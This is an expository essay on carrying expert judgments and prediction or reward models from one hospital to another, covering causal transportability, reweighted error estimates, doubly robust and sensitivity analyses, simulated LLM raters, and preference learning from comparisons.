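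A rule can carry over even when no pattern in the data does. In one of Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's examples, the label at the source is roughly one recorded digit minus another, while at the target the same digit is subtracted from a third. No set of digits predicts the label in the same way at both sites, but someone who knows which digits each site uses can learn subtraction at the source and apply it at the target. The same could be true of two hospitals that weigh frailty against expected benefit in the same way but measure frailty differently, one by grip strength and the other by a questionnaire.

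Conversely, the same norm can produce different labels. Suppose both hospitals refuse frail patients and admit everyone else, and their records show who lives in a nursing home but not who is frail. Around A, 80% of nursing-home residents are frail. B's region has more nursing-home places, so fitter people move in and only half of residents are frail. A therefore admits 20% of residents and B admits 50%. As in the schools example, arrows from the hospital's region and from frailty meet at nursing-home residence. B would face this problem even if it had chosen to follow A's norm, and the remedy is to record frailty.

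### Differences that run through a measured factor

Hospitals can still transfer judgments that differ if the whole difference runs through something they both measure. Call this factor K. It could be the number of free beds, whether the pharmacy stocks a certain drug, or which version of a guideline the doctors follow. The selection node then points at K and not at the label. The recorded facts and K are together S-admissible, and the formula is

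P*(admit | facts) = Σ P(admit | facts, K) × P*(K | facts).

A's data show how doctors respond to each value of K, and B's data show how often each value occurs there. Suppose A's specialists admit 80% of patients like the 88-year-old woman when several beds are free and 50% when one is left. A has one bed left on 10% of nights, so it admits 77% of such patients. B has one bed left on 70% of nights, so the formula predicts an admission rate of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 59% for B.

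This only works if K varied at A. *Variable selection for transportability* (2019) lists positivity as a second condition, alongside S-admissibility. Positivity means that every kind of case found at the target could also have occurred in the source data. If A always had several beds free, its labels would provide no information about 70% of B's nights. B's doctors might admit all or none of the patients on those nights, so their overall admission rate could be anywhere from 24% to 94%.

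The number of free beds changes from night to night, but most other candidates for K do not. A hospital usually has one drug list, one admission guideline and one cut-off for oxygen at a time. K is then the same in every record, so a model trained on those records cannot learn what the doctors would do under a different guideline.

Even if K did vary, something else may have varied with it. If A switched guidelines the same year three new consultants arrived, we could not tell from its records which change altered the labels. Busy nights could cause a similar problem if junior doctors cover most of them.

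A norm can itself serve as K if somebody measures it. If A records the thresholds of the four specialists in the earlier example, B can train a model on the verdicts of the specialist whose threshold is 0.30, the same as B's.

### Using several source hospitals

Combining records from several source hospitals can support a transfer that no single hospital's records could, because K may vary between hospitals even if it is fixed within each. If A follows one guideline and Hospital C follows the one used at B, the combined records from A and C cover both guidelines.

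Hospitals A and C also differ in many other ways, so comparing them will not isolate the guideline's effect unless B can measure those other differences or rule them out. With ten hospitals on each guideline, differences unrelated to the choice of guideline would tend to average out. But if mainly large teaching hospitals had adopted the newer guideline, the comparison would still mix up the guideline's effect with that of hospital size.

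Sources can also supply different parts of the same judgment. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) gives a formula for two sources that each resemble the target in only one respect. It could apply to admissions, for example, where a nurse at each hospital grades patients as frail or not and a doctor then decides whether to admit them. Nurses at B, the target, grade as C's do, and B's doctors respond to a grade as A's do.

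| For patients like the 88-year-old woman | Nurses grade as frail | Doctors admit if frail | Doctors admit if not frail | Share admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 30% | 20% | 90% | 0.69 |
| Hospital C | 60% | 50% | 100% | 0.70 |
| Hospital B, from C's grades and A's responses | 60% | 20% | 90% | 0.48 |

A and C admit almost the same share of these patients, and an average of the two would badly overestimate B's share. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, complains that the usual ways of combining studies amount to "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas". To use the better estimate, B must know in which respect each hospital resembles it and assume that nothing unrecorded affects both the nurse's grade and the doctor's decision.

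Adding more hospitals helps much less with a norm that nobody has measured, such as B's. Labels from ten hospitals would show how much their norms vary, but not which norm is closest to B's.

### Can anyone draw the diagram?

Nobody at B could draw this diagram with complete confidence. Hospitals differ at least slightly in almost everything, so an accurate diagram might have a node on every variable, and then the theory would not permit any transfer.

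In *Examples of the use of hierarchical modeling to generalize to new settings* (2012), a reply to Bareinboim, the statistician Andrew Gelman was uneasy about the causal-graph approach's focus on conditional independence, which either holds or does not. Gelman's own methods use hierarchical models, which treat each place as one member of a varied group and estimate how much the members differ. Bareinboim had asked what guarantees these methods provided, and Gelman answered that "there are no guarantees". He would use a hierarchical model even with only two places, by making a reasonable guess at the amount of variation.

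For B, this could mean borrowing the typical 2.25-fold difference in odds between hospitals around Paris. If A would admit half of a certain kind of patient, a hospital that differed from A by this factor would admit either 31% or 69% of them. That range is wide, but B would only have to assume that hospitals in its region vary about as much as those around Paris, not that its norm matches A's.

Pearl and Bareinboim accept that their method requires background knowledge, but argue that any principled study of cause and effect without experiments needs similar knowledge. Even if B never draws the diagram, it assumes that no node points at the label when it installs A's model unchanged and expects the output to match its own doctors' judgments. Drawing the diagram lets people object to that assumption. Pearl and Bareinboim remark that "the more explicit the assumption, the more criticism it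 invites", which they think is why researchers prefer to leave assumptions unstated. The criticism is useful to B, because a ward doctor with no interest in causal theory can still point out that B treats nursing-home residents differently.

B can also use the theory to decide when to stop looking for a formula. In 2012, Bareinboim and Pearl established a necessary and sufficient condition for carrying over a causal effect, given a diagram. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gave a complete algorithm for this decision, meaning that if it finds no formula, none exists without further assumptions. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* mentions a later complete algorithm for statistical relations such as classifiers, which is closer to what B needs. None of these results shows that the diagram is right, but B can run the analysis with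 and without each doubtful arrow and investigate only the arrows that change the answer.

Some researchers try to do without a known diagram. *Transportability without Graphs* (2025) proposes a Bayesian method for finding S-admissible sets from data. It assumes that outcomes have been observed at both sites, so B would already need labels. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's method builds many candidate predictors from source data and chooses among them using a few labelled target cases. It works well when some combination of rules learned at the source matches the target's rule, but B would have to label some cases to find out whether one does.

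### Bounds when no formula exists

If the data and the diagram do not determine a single answer, they may still limit it. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim call a quantity partially transportable if the source data and the diagram set an upper limit on its value at the target. The most useful such quantity is a model's error rate. Their method searches all targets that fit the data and the diagram and finds the one where the model does worst.

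In an artificial example with two source sites, one predictor relied on a feature whose relation to the label varied between sites. Its error was 1% and 4% at the sources but 49% at the target, and 90% at the worst target that fitted the diagram. Another predictor used only a feature that arose in the same way everywhere. Its error was 3% and 5% at the sources and 4% at the target, so the first predictor would have looked better in tests at the sources.

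A hospital model could go wrong in the same way. Suppose A's nurses insert a line to monitor blood pressure as soon as a specialist leans towards admitting a patient. A model that relies on the line will look excellent at A but may fail at B, where nurses insert lines for other reasons.

Jalaldoust and colleagues also tested their method on the task of telling from an image whether a handwritten digit was five or more. The digit's colour matched the answer 90% of the time at one source and 80% at the other, but at the target it could be related to the answer in any way. An ordinary classifier had a worst-case error of about 95%, and two classifiers trained with methods meant to cope with such changes had worst-case errors of 90% and 65%, all worse than guessing. A classifier trained for the worst case consistent with the diagram had an error of about 25%. The researchers point out that the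 comparison is not quite fair, because only the last classifier was trained using the information that colour was unreliable.

This method would not give B a useful ceiling if a node pointed at the label and B assumed nothing more, because B's doctors could then disagree with the model about every patient. B can narrow the range by assuming a limit on how far its norms differ from A's. In the earlier example, if B's doctors are never more willing to admit than A's, they admit at most 56% of patients. If they are also at least half as willing for each type of case, they admit between 28% and 56%, which includes the true figure of 34%. These limits come from B's knowledge of its own doctors, and the range will be wrong if that knowledge is wrong.

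*Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) takes a related approach when no exact mapping from the source to the target exists. It uses the best approximate mapping and gives a certified interval for the answer, which can be enough to make a decision. For example, if B would use A's model only if it agreed with B's doctors about at least 80% of patients, and the interval's upper bound for that agreement were 70%, B could reject the model without any labels from B.

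### Carrying over decisions instead of verdicts

B could also look for the decisions that lead to the best results for patients, instead of asking what any expert would say. Two papers from 2026 study how to learn such decision policies from several source sites. Both aim for a high "reward", which here means a measured outcome, not a reward model's score. Learning policies from outcomes requires causal assumptions of its own.

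Liao and colleagues point out that if only the mix of patients changes, the best decision for each patient stays the same, though the sources may contain too few patients of some kinds to show which decision is best for them. If the same decision for the same patient leads to different results at the target, the best policy may be quite different.

Hospital records are also a problem because doctors choose treatments for reasons the records omit. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) gives an example in which doctors give one treatment to the oldest fifth of patients and another to everyone else, and the data do not include age. With one choice of numbers, none of the patients on the first treatment recover, compared with 37.5% of those on the second. But if doctors gave everybody the first treatment, 40% would recover, compared with 30% if they gave everybody the second.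 The first treatment is better but looks useless because only the oldest patients get it, and they would not have recovered on either.

Liao and colleagues warn that a policy learned from such records may reproduce patterns of treatment withdrawal that arose when patients moved to comfort care. To correct for hidden causes, they use extra variables such as instruments, which influence the decision but affect the outcome only through it. The chance assignment of patients to doctors by an on-call rota might serve as an instrument. Their method combines the parts of each source that match the target, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case value given the remaining statistical uncertainty. They support the method with proofs and numerical experiments, not a hospital trial.

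Park and Lee need less from the sources. They use source data to put upper and lower bounds on the average reward of each action at the target. If an action's upper bound is below another action's lower bound, the learner can drop the first action without trying it, then choose among the rest by experience. Their guarantee holds only if the bounds are valid. They tested the method on simulated causal models. Hospital B could not freely experiment with intensive care admissions, but it could use such bounds to decide which admission rules are worth trying.

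With either method, B can define the reward itself, for example with its own 7-to-3 weighting of needed against needless admissions. It would still need to know what happens to its own patients who stay on the ward. If B's wards are less well staffed than A's, A's records will understate the risk of staying on the ward at B.

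## Estimating fit before local labels exist

Hospital B now has A's model, A's labelled records and the records of its own patients, but no labels from its own doctors. Before asking those doctors to label anything, B wants a rough estimate of how often the model would disagree with them. An error here is a case where the model's recommendation differs from the judgment of the hospital's own doctors.

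Suppose that in tests at Hospital A, the model misjudged 10% of less severe cases and 30% of more severe ones. A's patients are 70% less severe and 30% more severe, so the overall error is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 16%. Hospital B's patients are 40% less severe and 60% more severe. If the two error rates are the same at B, the model's overall error there would be 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 22%. The error is higher because B has a larger share of more severe cases, which the model misjudges more often.

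*Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) calls a characteristic like severity a prediction error modifier because a given model's average error varies with it. A difference in blood group between the hospitals' patients does not affect the overall error if the model errs equally often for every blood group. B can look for error modifiers using only A's test results, then check its own records to see whether those characteristics are more or less common at B than at A.

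### Two conditions

The 22% estimate is right only if two conditions hold. The first is no concept shift, meaning that the same record has the same chance of each label at both hospitals. The second is positivity, meaning that A's records could have included every kind of patient found at B.

For graded labels, the first condition requires more than equal averages. Suppose A's specialists all rate a certain kind of patient 3 out of 5 for severity, while half of B's doctors say 1 and the other half say 5. The average is 3 at both hospitals, but a model that predicts 3 has a squared error of 0 at A and 4 at B.

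The model does not have to use every fact that makes the first condition plausible. For example, if both hospitals record the number of free beds, B can use that number to adjust A's test results even if the model does not use it.

### Reweighting Hospital A's errors

B could calculate the 22% by hand because there were only two kinds of case. Real records contain dozens of facts and hardly any two are alike, so inverse-odds weighting makes the same adjustment record by record.

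B first pools A's test records with its own and fits a model, often a logistic regression, that predicts which hospital a record came from. For each of A's records, the model gives the odds that the record came from A. The weight is 1 divided by those odds, so A's patients count for more if they resemble B's. B then multiplies each of A's errors by its weight and divides the sum by the number of B's records. The table shows the calculation for 1,000 records from each hospital.

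| | Less severe | More severe |
|---|---|---|
| Records from A | 700 | 300 |
| Records from B | 400 | 600 |
| Odds that a record came from A | 1.75 | 0.5 |
| Weight | 0.57 | 2.0 |
| Errors in A's records | 70 | 90 |
| Errors after weighting | 40 | 180 |

The weighted errors add up to 220 per 1,000 records, or 22%, and B has not used any labels of its own. If B had supplied 2,000 records, every weight would have doubled, but B would have divided the total by 2,000 and gotten the same 22%.

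This method can estimate the error at B even if A's model is poor, because it averages the errors observed at A, whatever their cause. B must assume that doctors at both hospitals label by the same rule, but not that the model has captured that rule. Steingrimsson and colleagues simulated a misspecified model, one whose form cannot match the true relationship, by fitting a straight line to a curve. The line's average squared error was 34.5 on source data and 66.3 at the target, and the weighted estimate of the target error was also 66.3. The match was so close partly because the researchers used the correct form for the model that produced the weights, which B could not be sure of doing.

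The same weights can help retrain a misspecified model. In the simulation, weighted training reduced the straight line's error on the target population from 66.3 to 58.0. It slightly raised the error of a correctly specified curve, from 45.8 to 46.2, because that curve already fitted both populations and the weights only added noise.

### How many of A's records still count

Weighting makes some records count for much more than others, so the estimate is less precise than an unweighted one from the same number of records. The effective sample size, which measures this loss, is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the example, this is 1,000² / (700 × 0.57² + 300 × 2²), or about 700, so A's 1,000 weighted records give about the same precision as 700 unweighted ones.

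Tigre and Souto (2026) use this measure in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* to check whether a panel of consumers simulated by a language model covers a firm's real customers. They treat an effective sample size above 10% of the actual sample size as adequate, and recommend giving up below 1%. These cut-offs are working defaults, so B need not follow them exactly.

The effective sample size can also be high when the overlap is very poor. Only A's records have weights, so if A never treated anyone over 95, the weights would not show that B does. Tigre and Souto therefore also check how well a model can distinguish A's records from B's. If its AUC is above 0.95, they abandon the estimate, regardless of the effective sample size.

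### Two chances to be right

If the model behind the weights is wrong, the weighted estimate can be wrong too. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues, 2022) describes training another model on A's test results to predict how large the error will be for each kind of patient. B would then average the predicted errors over its own records. This second approach depends on predicting the errors well, but it needs no weights.

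Morrison and colleagues combine the two approaches in a doubly robust estimate, which is accurate in large samples if either helper model is correct. The estimate is the average predicted error at B plus a correction, which is the weighted average of actual minus predicted error at A.

Suppose the error model is poor and predicts 16% for everyone, so its average prediction at B is 16%. The actual error at A is 6 points below the prediction for less severe patients and 14 points above it for more severe ones. With correct weights, the correction is 0.4 × (−6) + 0.6 × 14 = 6 points, which brings the estimate to 22%. Now suppose the weights are wrong but the error model correctly predicts 10% for less severe patients and 30% for more severe ones. The average prediction at B is 22%, and the correction is zero on average because the predictions match A's results.

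Another problem arises if A's specialists labelled only some patients, such as those a junior doctor referred to them. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) extends the doubly robust estimate to this situation by also giving more weight to labelled patients who had been unlikely to get a label. This works if the recorded facts explain who got one.

They tested the method on intensive care records from several US hospitals, training a model at one hospital and estimating its error at three others with different kinds of patients. They simulated outcomes so that they would know the true error, and at all three hospitals their estimate was the least biased of the four they compared. They also used real laboratory results, which existed only for patients whose doctors had ordered the test. With these results, the unadjusted error at the first hospital was often well below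 the adjusted estimate for another. The accuracy of those adjusted estimates is unknown because untested patients have no results to check them against.

### Simulated raters

A language model could also play the doctors at B and label B's patients. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) studies this idea for ratings of chatbot answers. A developer might want to know how helpful users of a healthcare chatbot would find its answers, but have ratings only from crowdworkers, who tend to be younger and may have rated different conversations. For each case in both groups, a language model plays a person with the rater's recorded traits and adds a simulated rating.

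The estimate of the average rating in the target group is

θ̂ = (1/Nₜ) Σ μ̂(Wᵢ, Ŷᵢ) + (1/Nₛ) Σ α̂(Wⱼ, Cⱼ) [Yⱼ − μ̂(Wⱼ, Ŷⱼ)],

where the first sum runs over the Nₜ target cases and the second over the Nₛ source cases. W stands for the rater's traits and the content, Ŷ for the simulated rating and Y for the human one. The function μ̂ is a model, trained on source data, that predicts the human rating from W and Ŷ. C is 1 if the rater completed the rating and 0 otherwise. The weight α̂ is larger for combinations of rater and content that are more common in the target group, and for raters who were likely to drop out. It is zero where the human rating is missing.

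The method predicts the human rating for every target case and averages the predictions. It then adds the weighted average of the source residuals (actual rating minus predicted rating). The simulated ratings don't have to be accurate, because if the language model always scores ten points too high, μ̂ can learn to subtract ten.

Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on two collections of chatbot conversations, PRISM and DICES. In PRISM, the source conversations were about controversial topics and the target ones were unguided. In DICES, safety experts had flagged the source conversations for one type of harm and the target ones for several. The researchers varied how much the groups differed, how many raters dropped out and how good the simulated ratings were. The table gives averages over these conditions.

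| Method | PRISM: average error (scale of 1 to 100) | PRISM: 95% intervals containing the true value | DICES: average error (scale of 1 to 4) | DICES: 95% intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of source ratings | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Average of simulated ratings | 10.00 | 0% | 0.34 | 0% |
| Reweighting alone | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| RePPI, which combines human and simulated ratings but does not correct for differences between the groups | 0.63 | 66% | 0.04 | 40% |
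| Doubly robust, weights built from two separate models | 0.68 | 82% | 0.05 | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights learned directly | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

The last method did best on both collections, although 86% is still well short of 95%. Reweighting alone did worse than making no correction. Weighting free-text cases is risky because texts can differ in so many ways that good weights are hard to estimate.

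The PRISM result is weaker evidence than it looks because GPT-5 generated the ratings that counted as human. The researchers then made the "simulated" ratings by adding controlled error to GPT-5's. DICES has real human ratings, 25 for each of 300 conversations. The researchers made most of its simulated ratings by adding error to the human ones, but they also tried real language models. Those models' ratings had correlations of only about 0.2 to 0.4 with the human ones, and the doubly robust intervals still contained the true value much more often than RePPI's did.

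The method's main limitation for Hospital B is that it assumes no concept shift. It corrects for differences in the raters and in what they rated, but not for a difference in norms that the recorded traits fail to capture. If the two hospitals have the same mix of patients, and their doctors have the same ages, specialties and years of experience, the weights are all 1. The method then predicts that B's doctors will judge as A's specialists do, however different B's norm is.

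B could try to avoid this problem by adding "works at Hospital B" to the list of traits. The first condition would then hold automatically, but positivity would fail because none of A's specialists works at B. B could also describe its norm to the language model and ask it to play a doctor who is reluctant to admit the very old, but μ̂ would still translate the simulated answers into human ones using what it had learned from A's specialists. Without that translation, B would rely on the language model alone, and language models can be poor substitutes for people. Tigre and Souto cite a study of political attitudes in which 48% of the statistical relationships differed significantly between simulated and real respondents, and about a third of those pointed in the opposite direction.

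### Assuming a range of differences

Each method so far gives one number, which depends on a condition that B can't test without labels. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that no method of estimating accuracy without target labels works for every kind of shift. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that, without further assumptions, more patient records from B would not help. As Ulichney and Coston made the target's labels differ more from the source's, every estimator they tried became more biased, including their own.

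Sensitivity analysis replaces the doubtful condition with a range of assumptions. *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh, 2023) assumes that the chance of each label at the target is proportional to e^(ηy) times its chance at the source, where y is 1 for "admit" and 0 for "ward". This multiplies the odds of "admit" by e^η for every patient. If η is 0, the hospitals label alike. B repeats the estimate for each plausible value of η and reports all the results.

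For simplicity, suppose A's model recommends the ward for every less severe patient and intensive care for every more severe one. At A, the model is then wrong about the 10% of less severe patients whom the specialists would admit to intensive care and the 30% of more severe patients whom they would not.

| Odds of "admit" at B, compared with A | Less severe patients B would admit | More severe patients B would admit | Share of all B's patients admitted | Model's error at B |
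|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 times as high | 20% | 84% | 58% | 18% |
| The same | 10% | 70% | 46% | 22% |
| 2.25 times as low | 5% | 51% | 32% | 31% |
| 4 times as low | 3% | 37% | 23% | 39% |

The factor of 2.25 is the typical difference between hospitals around Paris. Many pairs there differed by more, so B should also look at the last row. It can probably ignore the first row, because it knows its doctors are the more reluctant ones. That leaves an error between 22% and 39%.

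Steingrimsson and colleagues suggest choosing the range by asking what overall rate of the outcome is plausible at the target. They applied this to a model that predicted death within ten years of heart surgery. In the source group, 18.6% had died, so they considered rates from half to twice that. Across those rates, the model's Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, ranged from 0.11 to 0.27. Predicting 50% for everybody would score 0.25, so the model could be quite useful or worse than that constant guess. B could similarly ask its doctors what share of patients they would admit if beds were plentiful.

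Another possible guide is how much the two hospitals' patients differ. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) found in sets of replication studies that the measured difference between two groups of participants tended to set an upper limit on the remaining, usually unmeasured, difference in results. But norms can differ even between hospitals with identical patients, so similar patients don't justify a narrow range for B.

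Even a wide range can miss the true value, because the calculation shifts every patient's odds by the same factor. If B's doctors would admit 25% of less severe patients and 60% of more severe ones, they would admit 46% overall, the same as under A's norm, but the model's error would be 34% instead of 22%. B's doctors are mainly reluctant to admit the very old, so it would be better to use separate factors for patients over 80 and for everyone else.

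Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, take a different approach. They put an upper limit on the damage from anything the data leave out, such as a characteristic of the people who labelled the texts. Their worst-case error is

adjusted estimate + ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν.

B can calculate σ, which measures how much the errors vary among patients with similar records, and ν, which measures how uneven the weights are. The other three numbers are assumptions about the missing characteristic. C_Y² is the share of the remaining variation in errors that it would explain, C_D² is the proportion by which it would raise the average squared weight, and ρ reflects how closely those two effects are correlated. In the 22% example, σ × ν is about 0.42. If C_Y² and C_D² are both 0.1 and ρ is 1, its highest value, the worst case is 22% +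 0.1 × 42%, or about 26%.

This limit applies only if A and B also overlap in the missing characteristic. If that characteristic is the doctor's decision threshold, some of A's specialists must use the same threshold as B's doctors.

### When the range is too wide

Whether a range is too wide depends on the decision B has to make. Suppose the error at B could be anywhere from 22% to 39%. If B would use the model only with an error below 20%, it can reject the model now without asking its doctors to label anything. If its limit is 30%, the error could be above or below it, so B needs labels from its own doctors. Refining the weights would not help, because the width of the range comes from not knowing B's norm.

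If B's limit were 40%, the whole range would be acceptable, but B should still collect some labels before using the model on patients, because the range is an assumption. Tigre and Souto apply the same rule to simulated consumers, holding that checks without human data can be enough to reject a simulated panel but never enough to trust it.

The analysis also shows which labels would be most useful. Between the second and last rows of the table, errors on less severe patients fall from 4 to 1 per 100 of B's patients, while errors on more severe patients rise from 18 to 38. B's doctors should therefore label mostly severe cases first, along with enough less severe cases to check that the model does as well on them as expected.

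## Transferring preferences learned from comparisons and choices

Suppose Hospital A had trained a reward model on its specialists' comparisons of care plans instead of on their "admit" and "ward" labels. Hospital B wants to use the reward model to pick the best of several plans for each of its patients. Comparing two plans is often easier for people than scoring one, but a comparison leaves out information that B may need.

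### What comparisons leave undetermined

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two plans' scores. If two plans for the same patient score 2 and 1, the first should win about 73% of comparisons. That percentage would stay the same if A's engineers added 10 to the score of every plan for that patient. They could add a different number for each patient, and the model would fit A's data exactly as well, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. In their terms, the patient's record is the prompt and the plans are the responses.

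B can therefore use such a model to rank plans for one patient, but not to rank patients. Suppose the intensive care plan scores 3 for the 88-year-old woman and 5 for a 60-year-old man. This does not mean he should get the last bed, because each score includes an arbitrary amount that depends on the patient. B could instead compare the gap between the intensive care and ward scores for each patient. That gap is well defined, but it reflects how reliably A's specialists choose intensive care, not how much they think the patient would gain. If every specialist slightly preferred intensive care for the woman, her gap would be enormous.

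### Which specialists compared which plans

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar borrow a framework from the study of medical treatments. In their version, the prompt and the two responses are the treatment an annotator receives, and the annotator's choice is the outcome. The reward model must predict what annotators would have chosen if they had received something else, such as a plan nobody has written yet. Four assumptions are enough to justify these predictions, although weaker ones sometimes suffice.

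| Assumption | What it requires | Question for Hospital A |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The recorded choice is the one the annotator would make on seeing that case and those responses | Would a specialist pick the same plan on a ward round as on the labelling screen? |
| Unconfoundedness | The cases and responses an annotator sees are unrelated to that annotator's preferences | Who decided which specialist compared which plans? |
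| Positivity | Every combination of case and responses could have come up | Did anyone compare a ward plan with an intensive care plan for a patient over 90? |
| Latent sufficiency | A limited set of features captures everything in the texts that affects the choice | Do the records and plans mention everything the specialists reacted to? |

Nearly every patient's record is unique, so positivity cannot hold for exact texts. Latent sufficiency makes positivity easier to satisfy, because the data need to cover only the combinations of features that matter, such as a frail patient with an aggressive plan.

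Unconfoundedness often fails when people write their own prompts. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts and laypeople use the same chatbot and rate its answers. The experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon and tend to like them. A model trained on everyone's ratings might favour jargon whenever the topic is obscure, even for a layperson newly diagnosed with a rare disease.

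The same thing could happen at A if geriatricians compared the plans for the oldest patients and intensive care doctors compared the rest. The comparisons would not show whether the oldest patients need gentler plans or geriatricians prefer gentler plans for everybody. This would matter when the model is used at B if intensive care doctors there look after patients of all ages.

A could give the model each specialist's role as an input, but this helps only if some specialists also judged cases outside their usual group. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with HH-RLHF, a collection of chatbot conversations. Annotators had picked the more helpful reply in one half and the more harmless reply in the other, and the two halves contain rather different prompts. The researchers used a version with artificial labels added, so every pair of replies had both a helpfulness and a harmlessness judgment.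 This let them vary how often the annotator's goal matched the type of prompt. They gave each model the annotator's goal as an input.

When the goal always matched the prompt type in training, all three models did well on new matched pairs. On mismatched pairs, such as a helpfulness judgment about a prompt from the harmlessness half, their accuracy was just under 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. This accuracy rose as the training data included more mismatched pairs.

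The model's design also affected the results. A model that computed a single description of the text and had a separate output for each goal did better on mismatched pairs than one that took the goal as an extra input. It improved again when the researchers penalised it if the annotator's goal could be detected in the description. In practice, annotators seldom state their goals so clearly, so A would probably find the problem harder to fix.

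Correlated features of the responses can also be hard to separate. In another experiment, the researchers used answers scored for truthfulness and for following instructions, and defined an artificial preference that weighted these scores 1/4 and 3/4. The models were trained on the texts and the resulting choices, without the scores. When the two scores were uncorrelated in training, accuracy was 69.3% on similar data and 64.5% on data where the correlation was negative. With a training correlation of 0.9, accuracy fell to 67.6% and 57.8%. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so ordinary data can cause much of this loss. A test at A would hardly reveal it, because accuracy on similar data fell by only 1.7 points.

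To reduce these problems, A could assign cases to specialists at random and ask them to give a reason for each choice. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) gives the example of a robot that picks up either a large red box or a small blue one. If an annotator always prefers the large red box, the choices don't show whether size or colour matters, but the annotator could explain this in one sentence. In the paper's experiments, adding reasons made reward models rely significantly less on features that accompanied the preferred option but weren't the reason for the preference.

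### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but is not an input to the model. At Hospital A, this could include the specialist's identity, the number of free beds or the house norm.

A model that gives each plan a single score must combine the choices made in different contexts. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training combines them using a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other options. The result assumes unlimited data in which every pair of options comes up equally often.

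Suppose there are three plans for the 88-year-old woman: full intensive care, a two-day trial of intensive care, and the ward. Specialists at both hospitals fall into two groups. The first group ranks full intensive care first, the trial second, and the ward last. The second ranks the trial first, the ward second, and full intensive care last. The first group makes 80% of the comparisons at A and would make 60% at B.

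| Plan | Borda count at A (first group 80%) | Borda count at B (first group 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full intensive care | **0.80** | 0.60 |
| Two-day trial | 0.60 | **0.70** |
| Ward | 0.10 | 0.20 |

At A, for example, the trial wins 20% of its comparisons with full intensive care and all of its comparisons with the ward, for an average of 60%. Full intensive care comes first at A and the trial comes first at B, even though both hospitals have the same two kinds of doctor and nobody has changed their mind. The trial would also come first at A if specialists from the second group had had more time for labelling.

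The trial is the Borda winner at B, even though 60% of B's comparisons favour full intensive care over it. If nobody had drafted a ward plan, full intensive care would have won. The plan the model ranks highest can therefore depend on which other plans A's staff wrote.

Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this rule gives annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences. If B's first group pretended to prefer the ward to the trial, the trial's count would fall to 0.40, and full intensive care would win with 0.60.

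The Borda count also gives too little weight to strong preferences. In one of Siththaranjan and colleagues' examples, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its users, most of whom come from high-income families. The majority mildly prefer not to hear about Pell Grants, which help low-income students, so the chatbot mentions them less. This is slightly better for most users and much worse for students who need the grant to afford college. The researchers prove that no method can always use such comparisons to identify the option with the highest average benefit, even with unlimited data. The ranking is correct if hidden context affects every option in the same random way, but that is unlikely when two groups of doctors hold different norms.

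A could look for hidden context with the method *Distributional Preference Learning* is named after. The model predicts a range of scores for each option rather than a single score, and the researchers calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that the visible features explain. On HH-RLHF, one version had an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined. The drop showed that the annotators had pursued different goals, although the model had not been given that information.

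This check would find a split among A's specialists, but like the usual measures of agreement, it would miss a norm they all share.

### New tasks judged by the same standards

Even if B's doctors shared all of A's norms, the model might fail on types of patients or plans that were rare at A. Several experiments test learned preferences on new tasks but make little or no deliberate change to whose norms apply.

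Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained two language models with five methods of learning from preferences. They moved the models from summarising Reddit posts to summarising news, from answering engineering questions to answering cooking questions, and from not helping with cybercrime to not helping with violence. For the summaries and answers, another language model judged whether each output was better than a reference text.

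With one of the methods, training on Reddit data raised the share of Reddit posts on which the model Llama-3.1-8B beat the reference from 45% to 81%, and the share of news articles from 16% to 51%. The gap between Reddit and news was almost the same before training as after, so the lower news score doesn't by itself show that the training failed to transfer. On the question-answering task, the untrained model also scored higher on cooking than on engineering. A drop in performance at a new site can therefore reflect harder cases, and B should compare A's model with a simple alternative on B's own patients.

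The most effective remedy was pseudo-labelling, which raised the news score for the same method to 83%. A larger language model wrote new answers for the target task, and the researchers marked each one as better than the original human answer. The trained models' outputs also became less varied. More seriously for B, no person at the target site expresses a preference. If B used a language model this way to pick better care plans, it would import that model's norms.

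A hospital can also infer what its experts want from what they do, using inverse reinforcement learning. This method looks for a reward (a score for each action in each situation) that would make the experts' actions the best choice, whereas imitation learning copies the actions themselves. A site where the same actions have different consequences could then use the reward to work out new actions. This could help B if its doctors have the same aims as A's but fewer beds and slower transfers.

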